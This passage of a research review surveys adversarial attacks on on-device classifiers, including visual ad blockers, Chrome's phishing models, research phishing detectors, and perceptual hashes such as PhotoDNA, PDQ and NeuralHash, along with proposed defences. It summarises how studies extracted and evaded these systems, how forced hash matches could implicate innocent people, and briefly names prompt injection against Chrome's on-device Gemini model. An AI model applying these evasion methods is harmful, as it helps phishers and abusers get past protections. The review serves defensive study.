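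The test shows that those particular pictures did not transfer. It is little evidence about pictures made for the new network, because Din and colleagues did not try to attack that network. An ad network can also respond to an update as readily as a publisher or phisher can, because it delivers ads afresh each time someone opens a page. Updates would still create some work for an advertiser with thousands of different ads, who would have to repeat the attack for each one unless a single perturbation covered them all.

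Din and colleagues argue better from Percival's design, which receives each picture as it is decoded from the image file, before the page's style rules apply. A transparent mask over the page therefore has no effect on it. A publisher who cannot edit the ads cannot hide them from Percival this way, although the ad network can still hide them by altering the pictures. Din and colleagues are also right that one picture cannot make Percival block another, because it classifies each picture separately. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated that kind of hijacking on their whole-page model. Percival's design prevents two of the attacks by examining less at a time, but it does not make the network itself more robust.

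### What became of visual ad blocking

Din and colleagues ran Percival in their own builds of Chromium and Brave, and it does not appear to have reached the browsers' ordinary users. In June 2022, eyeo, Sentinel's developer, reported in *Project Moonshot* that it had explored visual detection and discarded it. The company said that the approach was easy to dodge and had become a target of adversarial research, that the models were too heavy to run in a browser in real time, and that the same picture could be an ad in one place and ordinary content in another. This is the clearest sign that the attacks mattered in practice, although eyeo does not say how much weight each reason had.

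The company went back to analysing the page's code, this time with machine learning. In July 2022 eyeo announced that it had put a model into commercial use against websites that circumvent ad blocking (eyeo, 2022). By September 2023 the company preferred networks that treat the HTML as a graph of connected elements, according to eyeo's *AI: Engineering the future of ad filtering*. To produce results within milliseconds, the software used the graphics processor and examined only the parts of a page likely to contain ads. Quantisation almost halved the model's size.

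That account is also relevant to the plan to stay ahead of attackers by updating the model. The engineers had expected training to be the hardest part, but they spent most of their time getting models to users, and they had to overhaul that process because of new rules for browser extensions. Training takes nine minutes, a small part of the time needed to replace a model on millions of computers.

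eyeo calls its HTML models more robust than visual ones, but published no attack tests to support this. Tramèr and colleagues had warned in 2019 that nobody had tested machine-learning ad blockers of this kind against attackers with full knowledge of them. *A4* (2020) took up the question with attacks on AdGraph, which classifies ads by their web addresses and the structure of the page. The attacker has less freedom there. Almost any pixel can change slightly without consequences, but a change to the structure may alter how the page looks or stop it working.

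There is little research on such attacks. Rieder, Raschke and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: After Decades of Web Tracker Detection, What's Next?*, reviewed 59 studies of programs that detect web trackers and 16 related studies, some of them on ads. They found that few people use these detectors, so nobody knows how far trackers evade them in practice. They also found no study of adversarial attacks on them in a live environment.

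Larger models have made it easier to recognise ads without special training. In *XBIDetective* (2025), a general vision-language model was 86 per cent accurate at telling whether a screenshot of a website contained an ad. A version of the model that reasons before answering often reported ads that weren't there. The study was designed to compare how browsers display pages, and it tested no attacks.

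Some ads now have no distinctive appearance because a chatbot can work them into the text of its answer. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on one set of such ads and tested them on ads written in other styles or by other language models. Detectors that locate the exact words of the ad remained largely reliable. Lightweight detectors, which the researchers included because ad blocking has to run on users' devices, were brittle. The simulated advertisers only rewrote their ads and did not need a copy of the detector.

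## Chrome's phishing-page classifier

Chrome has checked pages for phishing on users' devices for at least ten years, whereas visual ad blocking never reached most people's browsers. A phishing page imitates a trusted site to steal passwords. Researchers have extracted and defeated two generations of Chrome's classifier, and others have measured how much phishing it catches when nobody has altered a page to fool it. These results can be used to check the five-premise argument against a product with over a billion users.

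### The rule-based filter

Chrome first looks up a page's address on a blocklist of known phishing sites. The classifier deals with pages that aren't on the list. Liang, Su and colleagues (2016), in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, reconstructed the classifier of the time from Chromium. It was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted evidence and converts the total, L, into a score between 0 and 1:

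L = w₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + … + w₂₁₃₀v₂₁₃₀

score = e^L / (1 + e^L)

Each w is the weight of one of 2,130 scoring rules. The first rule is a constant, and each of the others combines one to four features of the page's address, structure or wording. Each feature has a value from 0 to 1, and a rule's v is the product of its features' values, so a rule affects the score only if all its features are present. The filter flagged a page when its score reached 0.5, which happens when L reaches 0.

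An attacker who knows the rules can lower L by adding features with negative weights or removing features with positive ones. For example, a page with L = 1 scores 0.73. One rule that Liang and colleagues extracted has two features and a weight of −1.27. If the attacker adds both features to the page at full value, L falls to −0.27 and the score falls to 0.43, so the filter lets the page through.

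To keep the features secret, Google had the browser store only a hash of each one, a code that cannot be converted back to the original. But many features were ordinary words or parts of web addresses, so an attacker could hash likely candidates and look for matches. In about twelve hours, Liang and colleagues recovered 815 of the 1,009 features. This revealed 1,807 rules (84.8 per cent) completely, including most of those with high weights, and another 196 in part. They used the rules to alter 100 real phishing pages, all of which evaded the filter.

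### The image model

Google later added a neural network that examines how the page looks. Miao and colleagues extracted it from Chromium's memory in their 2023 study. The file was 3.05 MB and the network used 8-bit integers throughout. It worked like this:

1. The browser takes a screenshot of the page and shrinks it to 48 by 48 pixels.
2. It enlarges the result to 224 by 224 pixels, the size the network takes as input.
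3. The network produces 19 scores, one for harmless pages and 18 for different types of phishing page.
4. The browser compares each of the 18 phishing scores with its own threshold and treats the page as suspicious if any score is higher.

If the screenshot is 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, each pixel of the small version stands for 900 of the original, so the network receives colours and layout but no readable text. Enlarging the small version doesn't restore the lost detail. Google hashed the names of the 18 types, but Miao and colleagues inferred from the network's responses that the types may correspond to commonly imitated sites such as Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft and Netflix.

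The researchers collected 135 real phishing pages that the image model detected. They rebuilt the model in a form that let them compute gradients and used it to alter the pages, and all 135 then evaded detection. Chrome also still ran the rule-based filter, but only 20 of the pages needed further changes to get past it, and the methods from 2016 still worked. The tests used a local copy of the browser, so they cover its classifiers but not the blocklist or any checks on Google's servers.

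The attack took an average of 10.7 minutes per page on a laptop processor, with a range of 24 seconds to 88 minutes. Finding a suitable change to the 48-by-48 picture took 88 seconds on average. Most of the remaining time was spent computing a full-size page that would shrink to that picture and still look normal. The shrinking step therefore delayed the attacker more than the network did, but not enough to matter for an attack prepared offline.

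Miao and colleagues tested whether people notice the changes by showing 23 computer science students phishing pages, half of them altered, for five seconds each. The students flagged 34.0 per cent of the altered pages and 33.1 per cent of the originals as altered, which suggests that they were guessing.

The two percentages are not quite comparable, because any flag on an original page counted as an error, while a flag on an altered page counted as correct only if the student pointed to a changed area and to no unchanged one. The students may therefore have suspected altered pages more than 34 per cent of the time. But they had been told to look for oddities, unlike a real victim, and the study didn't test whether anyone would have typed in a password.

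In *Cloaking, Detonation, and Client-side Phishing Detection*, Lawrence, who works on Microsoft Defender, observes that attackers often don't need to hide such changes well, and shows two real phishing pages that stole passwords despite looking little like the sites they imitated.

### Two cheap defences

Miao and colleagues tried two ways of strengthening the image model. One was adversarial training, after which the model caught all 85 altered pages they had held back for testing. The 50 pages used for retraining included every type of phishing page in the collection, which made the test easier.

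The other defence was to filter noise out of the screenshot before classifying it. A median filter replaced each pixel with the middle value of its 5-by-5 neighbourhood, and a Gaussian filter replaced it with a weighted average over a 9-by-9 neighbourhood. With filtering, the original model detected 92 of the 135 altered pages (68.1 per cent). Filters this small add little computation, so they would fit within a tight latency limit.

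As with the retraining, the researchers did not let the attacker adapt to the filter. An attacker who knows about the filter can compute gradients through the filter and the network together to find changes that still work after smoothing. Such changes might be easier to see or take longer to find, but nobody has measured this for Chrome's model. Miao and colleagues suggest building the filter into the network as an extra layer, but the attacker would then receive it with the model. They give no false-positive rate for either defence, and a model that flagged every page would have passed both tests.

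### How a suspicious page reaches Google

When Chrome's classifier flags a page, it can protect other people as well as the person visiting it. *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* (Pourmohamad, Wirsz et al., 2024) traces the process through three years of Chromium's source code. The browser periodically downloads both models and their thresholds from Google, so Google can replace them without updating the browser. If either model scores a page above its threshold, the browser sends Google the page's address and 21 other pieces of information. Google's servers then decide whether the page is phishing, using a method outsiders can't see. They add confirmed pages to the Safe Browsing blocklist, which Firefox and Safari also use.

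Accounts differ on whether the user has to wait for this decision. According to Pourmohamad and colleagues, the browser shows a warning immediately. Miao and colleagues write that when the rule-based filter flags a page, Chrome blocks it only if Google confirms the result.

A phisher gains a lot by fooling the small model on the device. If the browser doesn't flag the page, it sends no report, and the server never examines the page unless Google finds it some other way. Triggering a false detection is harder, because the server must also classify the page as phishing before other users are affected. But Lawrence warns that an attacker could send forged reports about an innocent site, and a server that trusted them blindly could block the site worldwide.

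### How much ordinary phishing the browser caught

Evasion matters less if the classifier already misses most phishing. In May 2020, Pourmohamad and colleagues opened 300 known phishing sites in the browser and found that 34 per cent never went through the rule-based classifier, most often because the model had failed to load.

In about a tenth of these failures, the browser could not extract the page's features in time. Chrome allowed 500 milliseconds for this and abandoned the classification if it took longer. The researchers confirmed that an attacker can exploit this limit by making a page slow to process. A model more robust to adversarial examples would not prevent this, because the browser gives up before running the model.

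The rule-based model detected 14 per cent of the pages that the browser classified, or about 9 per cent of all the sites visited. The paper is inconsistent about the date of this result. It gives 14 per cent both for the 2020 test and for the last version examined, but elsewhere puts the share of missed pages in May 2020 at 96 per cent. The 14 per cent figure doesn't include the image model, although it is often quoted for Chrome's phishing detection as a whole.

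Pourmohamad and colleagues also measured how quickly a detection in one browser protects other users. They built harmless copies of phishing pages, visited them in Chrome without reporting them, and checked for seven days whether Safe Browsing blocked them. In 2020 it blocked only one of 175 unreported sites. The table shows the results from April 2023, when Chrome also had the image model. Enhanced Protection is an optional setting that also checks addresses with Google in real time.

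| Type of page | Setting | Blocked within seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Login page, random address | Standard | 18 of 35 |
| Login page, suspicious address | Standard | 16 of 35 |
| Login page, random address | Enhanced | 23 of 35 |
| Cloaked login page, random address | Standard | 1 of 35 |
| Cloaked login page, suspicious address | Enhanced | 3 of 35 |
| No login form, random address | Standard | 0 of 35 |
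| No login form, random address | Enhanced | 0 of 35 |

The researchers report that no uncloaked login pages were blocked in the first half hour, 10 per cent were blocked within an hour and 51 per cent after seven days. This was a clear improvement on 2020, but still slow. They cite earlier work in which 75 per cent of victims had reached a phishing page before it was blocklisted.

A cloaked page looks harmless to a security company's crawler and shows the fake login form only to likely victims. The figures for cloaked pages are very low, even though detection on the device should be good at catching them, since the phisher has to show the victim the real attack. Pourmohamad and colleagues suspect that Google's server visits a reported page before confirming it. If so, a cloaked page could fool the server even after the browser had flagged it correctly.

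From Chromium's design, they infer four constraints on any phishing detector inside a browser:

- It must use only information available on the device.
- Its model must be simple, though they admit that they cannot define this precisely.
- It must be fast, with Chrome's half-second limit as the benchmark.
- It must work against phishing in general and not just one kind, such as attacks on users of cryptocurrency.

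The researchers then reviewed 25 research papers from 2018 to 2023. Nine did not propose a relevant detector, and each of the other 16 violated at least one constraint. One detector took about 800 milliseconds on a harmless page and 3 seconds on a malicious one. The researchers inferred the constraints from Google's code rather than from a stated policy, but the constraints explain why better detectors in the literature had not replaced Chrome's.

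### What phishers do to their pages

Many research detectors compare a page with a stored set of logos or screenshots. If the page looks like a known brand but its address doesn't belong to that brand, they classify it as phishing. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues tested seven visual detectors, most of which work this way. They did not test Chrome's. They ran six of the seven on 451,514 real phishing sites imitating 270 brands, and measured false positives on 2,500 snapshots of popular harmless sites.

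| Detector | What it compares | Phishing detected | Harmless pages flagged | Time per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhishIntention | Logos | 52.7% | 0% | 0.24 s |
| Phishpedia | Logos | 70.5% | 16.2% | 0.34 s |
| Involution | Logos | 66.7% | 4.0% | 0.1 s |
| PhishZoo | Logos with screenshots | 86.3% | 93.9% | 16 min |
| VisualPhishNet | Screenshots | 41.3% | 13.5% | 2.27 s |
| EMD | Screenshots | 30.3% | 26.4% | 23.5 s |

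PhishZoo detected the most phishing pages, but only because it flagged almost every page. PhishIntention flagged no harmless pages but missed nearly half of the phishing pages. The seventh detector, DynaPhish, looks brands up with a web search and took more than 13 seconds per page, so the researchers tested it on a smaller sample. It also had no false positives, but detected only 22 per cent of the phishing pages. Even the fastest detector, Involution, used 53 million weights, while Chrome's image model had room for about three million at one byte each.

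To find out why the detectors failed, Ji and colleagues examined 1,000 missed pages from each of six detectors by hand. For the four that use logos, between 24 and 65 per cent of the misses involved a logo that looked like the real one. The rest had visible differences:

- An outdated logo accounted for 19.4 per cent of Phishpedia's misses and 15.4 per cent of PhishIntention's.
- A changed background behind the logo accounted for 15.7 per cent of Phishpedia's misses.
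- Text added to a picture accounted for 15.3 per cent of Involution's misses.
- The complete absence of a logo accounted for between 3.7 and 8.8 per cent of each detector's misses.

The paper calls these evasion strategies, but a missed page doesn't show that the phisher meant to evade the classifier. An old logo may come from an old phishing kit, a ready-made set of files for building phishing pages.

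Most of the logos that looked genuine but went undetected scored just below the detectors' similarity thresholds. Ji and colleagues treat this as a possible sign of adversarial manipulation, but it is weak evidence that phishers compute perturbations. Every missed logo scores below the threshold, and one that closely resembles the original would often fall only a little short by chance.

Crude changes also reduced detection more than gradient-based ones in the researchers' own tests. The researchers altered logos on copies of 110 brands' pages and gave the pages misleading addresses. Phishpedia detected 67.7 per cent of the pages with unaltered logos, 58.3 per cent after projected gradient descent, 17.9 per cent after recolouring and 11.4 per cent after removal of the logo. The comparison somewhat favours the crude methods, because the researchers didn't tailor the perturbed logos to each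 detector. But it supports the sceptics' view that phishers have little need of gradient-based attacks against such a detector.

### Reading the page's code

A classifier can avoid attacks on pixels by examining a page's code. Saha Roy and Nilizadeh built a browser extension that does this entirely on the user's computer (*PhishLang*, 2026). It extracts the parts of a page that carry meaning or do something, such as headings, forms, links and scripts, and passes them to a small language model called MobileBERT. The researchers chose MobileBERT after training nine language models on the same task. The table shows the median time and memory that four of them needed per page.

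| Model | Weights | Accuracy | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileBERT | 25 million | 96% | 0.39 s | 74 MB |
| TinyBERT | 15 million | 85% | 0.78 s | 495 MB |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 94% | 0.85 s | 502 MB |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 97% | 33.71 s | 4,873 MB |

Llama 2 was one percentage point more accurate than MobileBERT, but took 86 times as long and used 66 times as much memory. TinyBERT took twice as long as MobileBERT despite having fewer weights, so the times depend partly on the software and hardware. On a cheap computer with a Celeron processor and 2 GB of memory, the finished extension took a median of 0.73 seconds per page and at most 1.95 seconds. This is fast enough to warn someone before they finish typing a password, but too slow to check every page before showing it.

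The false-positive rate is harder to judge. MobileBERT's precision and recall in the test imply that it wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of harmless pages, which is far too many for a browser. In a live trial on 42.7 million newly certified domains, it flagged 25,796. Of the 2,500 checked by hand, 95.5 per cent were phishing, which implies false alarms on about 0.003 per cent of all domains in the trial. The rate in ordinary browsing is probably between these two figures, because many new domains have little content and popular sites have real login forms.

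Saha Roy and Nilizadeh applied 15 of 16 known ways of changing a page's code without changing its appearance, omitting one that alters the site's icon, which PhishLang ignores. For each of 6,725 phishing pages, an algorithm tried combinations of changes and used the model's score to choose among them, with a limit of 35 queries. The algorithm fooled the original model on 899 pages, or 13 per cent. The researchers then changed how the extension reads code and retrained the model on altered pages, after which the algorithm fooled it on 91 pages, or 1.4 per cent.

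Many of the changes add content that the visitor can't see, so the researchers made the extension ignore hidden elements. This is a stronger defence than retraining, because the attacker's hidden text no longer reaches the model, and it takes almost no computing time. The defence works only if the extension can detect what is hidden, and Lawrence lists several ways to conceal text, such as using white text on a white background. He also notes that a phisher can put words in pictures, which a program that processes only text will miss. None of the 15 changes uses this method.

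The test also gave the attacker much less access to the model than an on-device attacker would have. PhishLang's code is public, so a phisher could compute gradients or query the model thousands of times. The researchers tested the improved version against the same kinds of change but did not design new ones to defeat it. The result is good evidence that the improved version resists phishers who reuse known tricks, but little evidence that it resists someone who studies the extension.

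PhishLang detected far more new phishing sites than Chrome in a test by Saha Roy and Nilizadeh. They created 500 imitation phishing sites, 400 of which used some form of evasion, and visited them as soon as they were online. PhishLang detected 91.4 per cent, Chrome with Enhanced Protection 44.2 per cent, and Chrome's on-device detection alone 15.4 per cent. After seven days, Google's service had reached 67.2 per cent. The researchers built the sites around the same kinds of evasion they had used to improve PhishLang, which favours their own tool. They also didn't compare false positives, which commercial products have to keep very low.

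### What Chrome and Edge run now

Microsoft Edge still runs its scareware model on the user's computer. The model compares full-screen pages with thousands of sample scams and sends no images to Microsoft, according to Microsoft's *Stand up to scareware with scareware blocker*. Scareware depends on filling the screen, so a scammer who avoids full-screen mode to escape the check weakens the scam. The scammer can still try to alter the page so that the model misclassifies it, and Microsoft has published no results from such attacks.

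Edge has also begun to connect local detections to a server. Microsoft's *Protecting more Edge users with expanded Scareware blocker availability and real-time protection* (2025) describes a scam that posed as law enforcement and had reached 30 per cent of its targets before the first user reported it. Edge 142 added a sensor that can notify SmartScreen, Microsoft's blocklist service, as soon as the model flags a page. Microsoft initially left the sensor off by default. A faster reporting process had already reduced the scam's reach when it reappeared on another site, where SmartScreen began blocking it after it had reached 5 per cent of its targets.

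Bawa, Lim and Lu (2025), in *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome*, announced that Chrome 137 would use Gemini Nano, a much larger on-device model, to examine pages with signs of a scam, such as an attempt to take over the keyboard. The model extracted information such as the page's purpose, and Safe Browsing made the final decision. Google found that the average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes, but Pourmohamad and colleagues had measured a median of 110 minutes before Safe Browsing blocked a site that Chrome had detected. Preparing a page with Miao and colleagues' method takes about as long as the average malicious site lasts, but the phisher can reuse the page at a new address.

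Even a small language model required too much computation to run on every page. Bawa and colleagues write that Chrome ran it sparingly, in the background and with limited use of the graphics processor. They name two attacks still under study: prompt injection, in which text on the page gives the model instructions, and "timing bypass". In January 2026, a test version of Chrome added a switch to turn off the on-device model, as Collins reported in *You can now turn off the Google Chrome AI model*.

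In October 2026, Google moved this check to a more powerful Gemini model on its own servers, according to ETV Bharat's *Chrome Adds New Defences To Fight Online Scams* (2026). The on-device version worked only on computers and phones that could run the model, according to Punto Informatico's *Google Chrome*, while the new one covers everyone who uses Enhanced Protection. Chrome now also shows a milder warning for pages that are suspicious but not clearly dangerous. Google says Enhanced Protection makes users ten times safer, but mobiFlip's *Google Chrome verbessert Schutz vor Phishing und Online-Betrug* notes that this figure compares the number of warnings shown, not attacks prevented.

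After the move, scammers no longer have the main scam model on their own devices. A scammer can still open a page in Chrome and see whether a warning appears, but each test now involves Google's servers, and the scammer can't compute gradients through the model. The move also means that some page text leaves the user's device. To limit this, Chrome sends text only when a page shows strong signs of a scam, so a scammer who can keep a page from showing those signs also avoids Gemini's check.

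## Matching images on the phone with perceptual hashes

Chrome's classifiers have to judge pages that nobody has seen before. Some software has the narrower task of recognising copies of pictures already on a list, such as known images of child sexual abuse. It uses a perceptual hash, a short code that an algorithm computes from an image so that similar-looking images get similar codes. Companies and researchers have proposed running this check on people's phones, which would give a copy of the algorithm to anyone who wants to evade it.

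### Recognition as a distance test

The software stores the codes of its reference images. It computes the code h(X) of each new image X and flags the image if

d(h(X), h(R)) ≤ T

for at least one reference image R. Here d is the distance between two codes and T is the threshold. For codes made of bits, d is usually the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which the two codes differ.

Suppose that codes have eight bits, the reference image has the code 10110010, and T is 2.

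| New image | Code | Distance | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resized copy of the reference image | 10110110 | 1 | Yes |
| Unrelated picture | 01000111 | 6 | No |
| Copy altered to evade detection | 10010111 | 3 | No |
| Unrelated picture altered to match | 10100010 | 1 | Yes |

A wider threshold makes evasion harder but causes more accidental matches. Of the 256 possible codes, 37 lie within two bits of the reference code and 93 within three. If unrelated pictures had random codes, raising T from 2 to 3 would increase the rate of false matches from 14 to 36 per cent but would force the attacker to change only one more bit. Real codes are much longer, so an accidental match with any one reference image is rare. But the software compares each picture with the whole database, so the risk grows roughly in proportion to the number of reference images.

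A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it can match only exact copies of a file. A perceptual hash changes gradually as the image changes, so it can also match resized or compressed copies. This also helps an attacker, who can check after each small alteration whether the image's hash has moved further from the reference hash.

Perceptual hashing can match only pictures on the list, whereas a trained classifier such as Apple's nudity filter can also flag new photographs. However, adding a picture to the list requires no retraining.

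### PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash

Most of the research concerns three hashes:

- PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed in 2009, measures the edges in 36 overlapping parts of a small greyscale copy and records them as 144 numbers. Companies can use it only under a confidentiality agreement, but a working copy has leaked.
- PDQ, which Facebook published in 2019, describes the coarse pattern of light and dark in 256 bits.
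- NeuralHash, which Apple announced in 2021, uses a neural network with 1.8 million weights to turn a picture into a list z of 128 numbers. It then computes 96 weighted sums of these numbers and sets each bit to 1 or 0 depending on whether the sum is positive or negative.

NeuralHash is a neural network, so an attacker can compute gradients through it. PhotoDNA and PDQ don't allow this directly, so attackers estimate the gradients from the hashes they output.

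Online services have long run such hashes on their own servers. End-to-end encryption prevents this, because only the sender and the recipient can see the picture. *Squint Hard Enough* (Prokos, Fendley and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to match pictures before the phone encrypts them. The phone can store the database and compare the codes itself, but anyone who takes the app apart can extract the database. The phone can send each picture's code to a server, as Microsoft's Edge Hash does, but the provider also receives codes for harmless pictures. Or the phone and the server can compare codes using a cryptographic protocol that hides the pictures from the server and the database from the phone.

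The codes reveal a little about the pictures. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021) trained a network to guess which of 1,000 categories a picture belonged to from its NeuralHash code alone. The network was right 4.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guesses.

Apple chose the cryptographic option and planned to compare each photo on its way to iCloud, its online storage, with an encrypted database on the phone. Its servers could decrypt the matching photos only after an account exceeded a set number of matches. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022. *Using Perceptual Hashing for Targeted Content Scanning* (2023) describes a similar proposal by two academics, Kulshrestha and Mayer.

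In the European Union, Regulation 2021/1232 temporarily allowed messaging services to scan for child sexual abuse material. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a law that could make scanning compulsory, which raised the question of whether it would apply to encrypted services.

### Evasion

In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021) tested PDQ and four simpler hashes, including the average hashing that one ad blocker used to find logos. They assumed black-box access, so the attacker could obtain the hash of any picture. In ten runs with 1,000 pictures each, they got more than 99.9 per cent past detection at every threshold they tried. The only failure was one picture in one run against average hashing.

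A provider might respond by adding altered copies to the database. To test this, Jain and colleagues attacked 100 pictures 50 times each. The altered copies of a picture differed from one another by about the threshold distance, so adding one copy to the database would seldom help detect another.

Struppek and colleagues extracted NeuralHash from a Mac and attacked it with white-box access. They changed the hash of every one of 10,000 pictures, but they counted a single changed bit as success, which would be enough only against a system that requires an exact match. They also succeeded every time when they required half of the bits to change. Those altered pictures had an average structural similarity of 0.96 to the originals, where 1 means identical. Ordinary edits in a photo program, which require no knowledge of the model, also changed many bits.

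### What a wider threshold costs

Jain and colleagues estimated how many harmless pictures each hash would flag per day on WhatsApp. They used a 2017 figure of 4.5 billion pictures shared daily and assumed a database of 100,000 reference images. The threshold, in bits, is in brackets.

| Hash | Narrow threshold | Middle threshold | Wide threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ (256 bits) | 1 million (70) | 130 million (85) | 1.6 billion (90) |
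| pHash (64 bits) | 2 million (6) | 104 million (10) | 3.3 billion (14) |
| dHash (64 bits) | 3 million (4) | 106 million (9) | 796 million (12) |
| Average hashing (64 bits) | 175 million (3) | 496 million (5) | 1.1 billion (7) |

The wide thresholds forced the attacker to make larger changes but did not stop the attack. With a database of 500,000 images, 23.4 per cent of the altered pictures still got past PDQ at its widest threshold. Most of the others were flagged only because they resembled some other reference image, and a large share of harmless pictures were flagged for the same reason.

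The estimates come from a standard research collection, so the rates for people's private photos may differ. The rates also rise with the size of the database. At the narrow threshold, PDQ wrongly flagged about 0.02 per cent of pictures with 100,000 reference images and 0.11 per cent with 500,000. The US clearing house for reports of child abuse images says its database holds 47.2 million. A provider with that many reference images would need a much narrower threshold, which smaller alterations could evade.

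Apple gave a far lower rate for NeuralHash. According to Open Privacy, a Canadian non-profit organisation, Apple claimed three false matches per 100 million pictures but assumed one per million as a precaution. At WhatsApp's volume, one per million would mean 4,500 false matches a day. These rates cover only accidental matches, not pictures that someone has altered to match.

Apple's rule of waiting for several matches makes accidental matches alone less likely to expose an account, but it may not help against evasion. Jain and colleagues modelled users who each send 1,000 pictures, including 100 altered illegal ones if the user is an offender. For the hashes they tested, the system flagged altered illegal pictures about as often as harmless ones, so offenders and innocent users were about equally likely to reach any given number of matches.

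### Why another study found the hashes robust

Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, reporting that PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash show "notable robustness" against black-box evasion under realistic limits. They allowed the attacker about 5,000 queries per picture and an average change of less than 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and required the attack to change at least 30 per cent of the hash. The table shows how often their best attack succeeded on 100 pictures, both at that threshold and for smaller changes to the hash.

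| Hash | At least 10% of the code | At least 20% | At least 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| NeuralHash | 99% | 77% | 28% |
| PDQ | 64% | 10% | 1% |

The figures support the conclusion for PDQ, but not for PhotoDNA. For NeuralHash, the answer depends on the threshold.

Much of the disagreement over PDQ comes from differences in how many queries the attacks made. Jain and colleagues allowed up to eight million queries per picture and got 73 per cent of pictures past PDQ's widest threshold, with an average change of no more than 0.1 per pixel. Passing that threshold required changing about 35 per cent of the hash. Madden and colleagues write that slow software limited how many queries they could make, but an attacker with the hash function on their own phone can keep querying it for days.

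Access matters even more for NeuralHash. In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested white-box and black-box attacks on it at the same threshold, 20 per cent of the code. The white-box attacks always succeeded, while black-box attacks with at most 1,500 queries succeeded 35.2 per cent of the time. Madden and colleagues left out white-box attacks because companies keep their algorithms confidential and Apple has updated NeuralHash since researchers extracted it. But if a new version runs on phones, attackers can try to extract that one too.

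The studies also measure image quality differently. Struppek and colleagues tried to preserve structural similarity and set no limit on the change to individual pixels, whereas Madden and colleagues rejected any picture that exceeded their limit on pixel change. Brightening a whole picture by 0.1 would exceed that limit but leave the picture recognisable. People who share illegal images may not care about slight damage, so the limit is probably stricter than the one a real attacker faces.

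Madden and colleagues propose flipping some of the code's bits at random. Flipping a tenth of the bits cut the success rate of the best attack on PhotoDNA from 92 to 27 per cent. But on a phone, the owner could run the hash without the flips. The flips also move the codes of genuine copies away from the reference, leaving them less margin before they exceed the matching threshold.

Sun, Kim and colleagues offer a stronger defence for online platforms. Before publishing a picture, the platform alters it slightly so that its code is harder to change. When someone uploads a possible copy, the platform compares many noisy versions of the two pictures and takes the majority result. Across eight hashes, the defence cut the average success rate of white-box attacks from 98.6 to 11.8 per cent. One of the eight matched every pair of unrelated pictures, so its perfect score against evasion is weak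 evidence of robustness.

The defence does not transfer well to scanning phones for abuse images. The provider does not publish those images, so it cannot alter them first, and the noisy comparisons alone left attackers with a success rate of 43.8 per cent. The comparisons also take time, since the study used 100 to choose each answer and 5,000 more to certify it. If a phone needed 10 milliseconds to hash a picture, the answer would take one second and the certificate another 50.

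### Forced matches

An attacker can also make a harmless picture match one in the database. Struppek and colleagues built a stand-in database from 20,580 photographs of dogs and altered 10,000 other pictures to match it. Of the altered pictures, 90.81 per cent had the same NeuralHash code as one of the dog photographs. For each picture, they targeted the nearest code in the database, so an attacker who knew only a few codes would find this harder.

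Prokos and colleagues forced 17 of 30 pairs of pictures to match under PhotoDNA, or 27 with the best version of their attack. Under PDQ, they forced all 30 to match. Each attack took a few hours. PhotoDNA's users keep their thresholds secret, so the researchers chose values just below the smallest distance between any two of 157 different pictures. Attacks prepared on a surrogate network never worked, which suggests that secrecy would help if the algorithm stayed secret.

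Madden and colleagues could not force a single match, but they again limited the queries and required the two codes to differ by less than 10 per cent, compared with about 35 per cent for PDQ in the earlier study. Prokos and colleagues could also produce identical PDQ codes, though only with heavy visible noise.

Unlike evasion, a forced match can implicate an innocent person. Prokos and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. Someone could circulate a harmless-looking picture that matches an illegal one, so that the system flags everyone who forwards it. Or someone could alter an illegal picture so that its hash matches that of a legitimate picture, such as a political image, and get the altered picture into the database. The system would then flag people for sending the unaltered legitimate picture.

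A human reviewer may recognise the mistake, but by then the provider has decrypted and looked at a private picture. Providers often ban the accounts of people they report, even when the police find that the match was false.

### A second, secret hash on the server

The security blog Educated Guesswork describes three safeguards Apple planned against forced matches: a secret database, a second perceptual hash and human review. The secret database protects only partly, because anyone who has a listed picture and knows the algorithm can compute its hash. Once an account had passed the match threshold, Apple's servers would apply the second hash to low-resolution copies of the matching pictures and send only those that matched again to a reviewer.

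The second hash, on the server, is a good defence against outside attackers. They have no copy of it and receive no answer from it, so they can't use gradients or repeated queries. A picture altered to match NeuralHash would match an unrelated hash only by chance, or if the two hashes shared a weakness. The server also has more time than a phone that must process a picture before sending it.

The second hash protects less well against the provider itself, a government that controls the provider, or an employee with access. A related worry is that someone might add other kinds of pictures to the database. Apple said this would have no effect unless someone also told its reviewers which pictures to flag and coerced them into doing so, 9to5Mac reported. Prokos and colleagues trust such internal controls less, and cite Twitter employees whom US prosecutors charged in 2019 with spying on critics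 of Saudi Arabia.

The second hash does not prevent evasion either, because a picture that gets past the first hash never reaches it. The second hash also requires a server that can decrypt the pictures it checks. Struppek and colleagues point out that this undermines the privacy that matching on the phone was meant to protect.

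## Training small models to resist attack

Training a model to resist adversarial examples makes the model itself harder to fool, which hiding it, replacing it often or checking its decisions on a server does not. This is the best reply to the argument's third premise, that the classifier has too little time and hardware for a defence, because the developer does the extra work in a data centre before release. The finished model runs as fast as an ordinarily trained model of the same structure.

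### Adversarial training

Ordinary training searches for weights w that make the average loss over the training examples small. Adversarial training searches for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

minimise over w the average of [ max L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

Here f is the model with weights w, x is a training image, and y is its correct label. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD).

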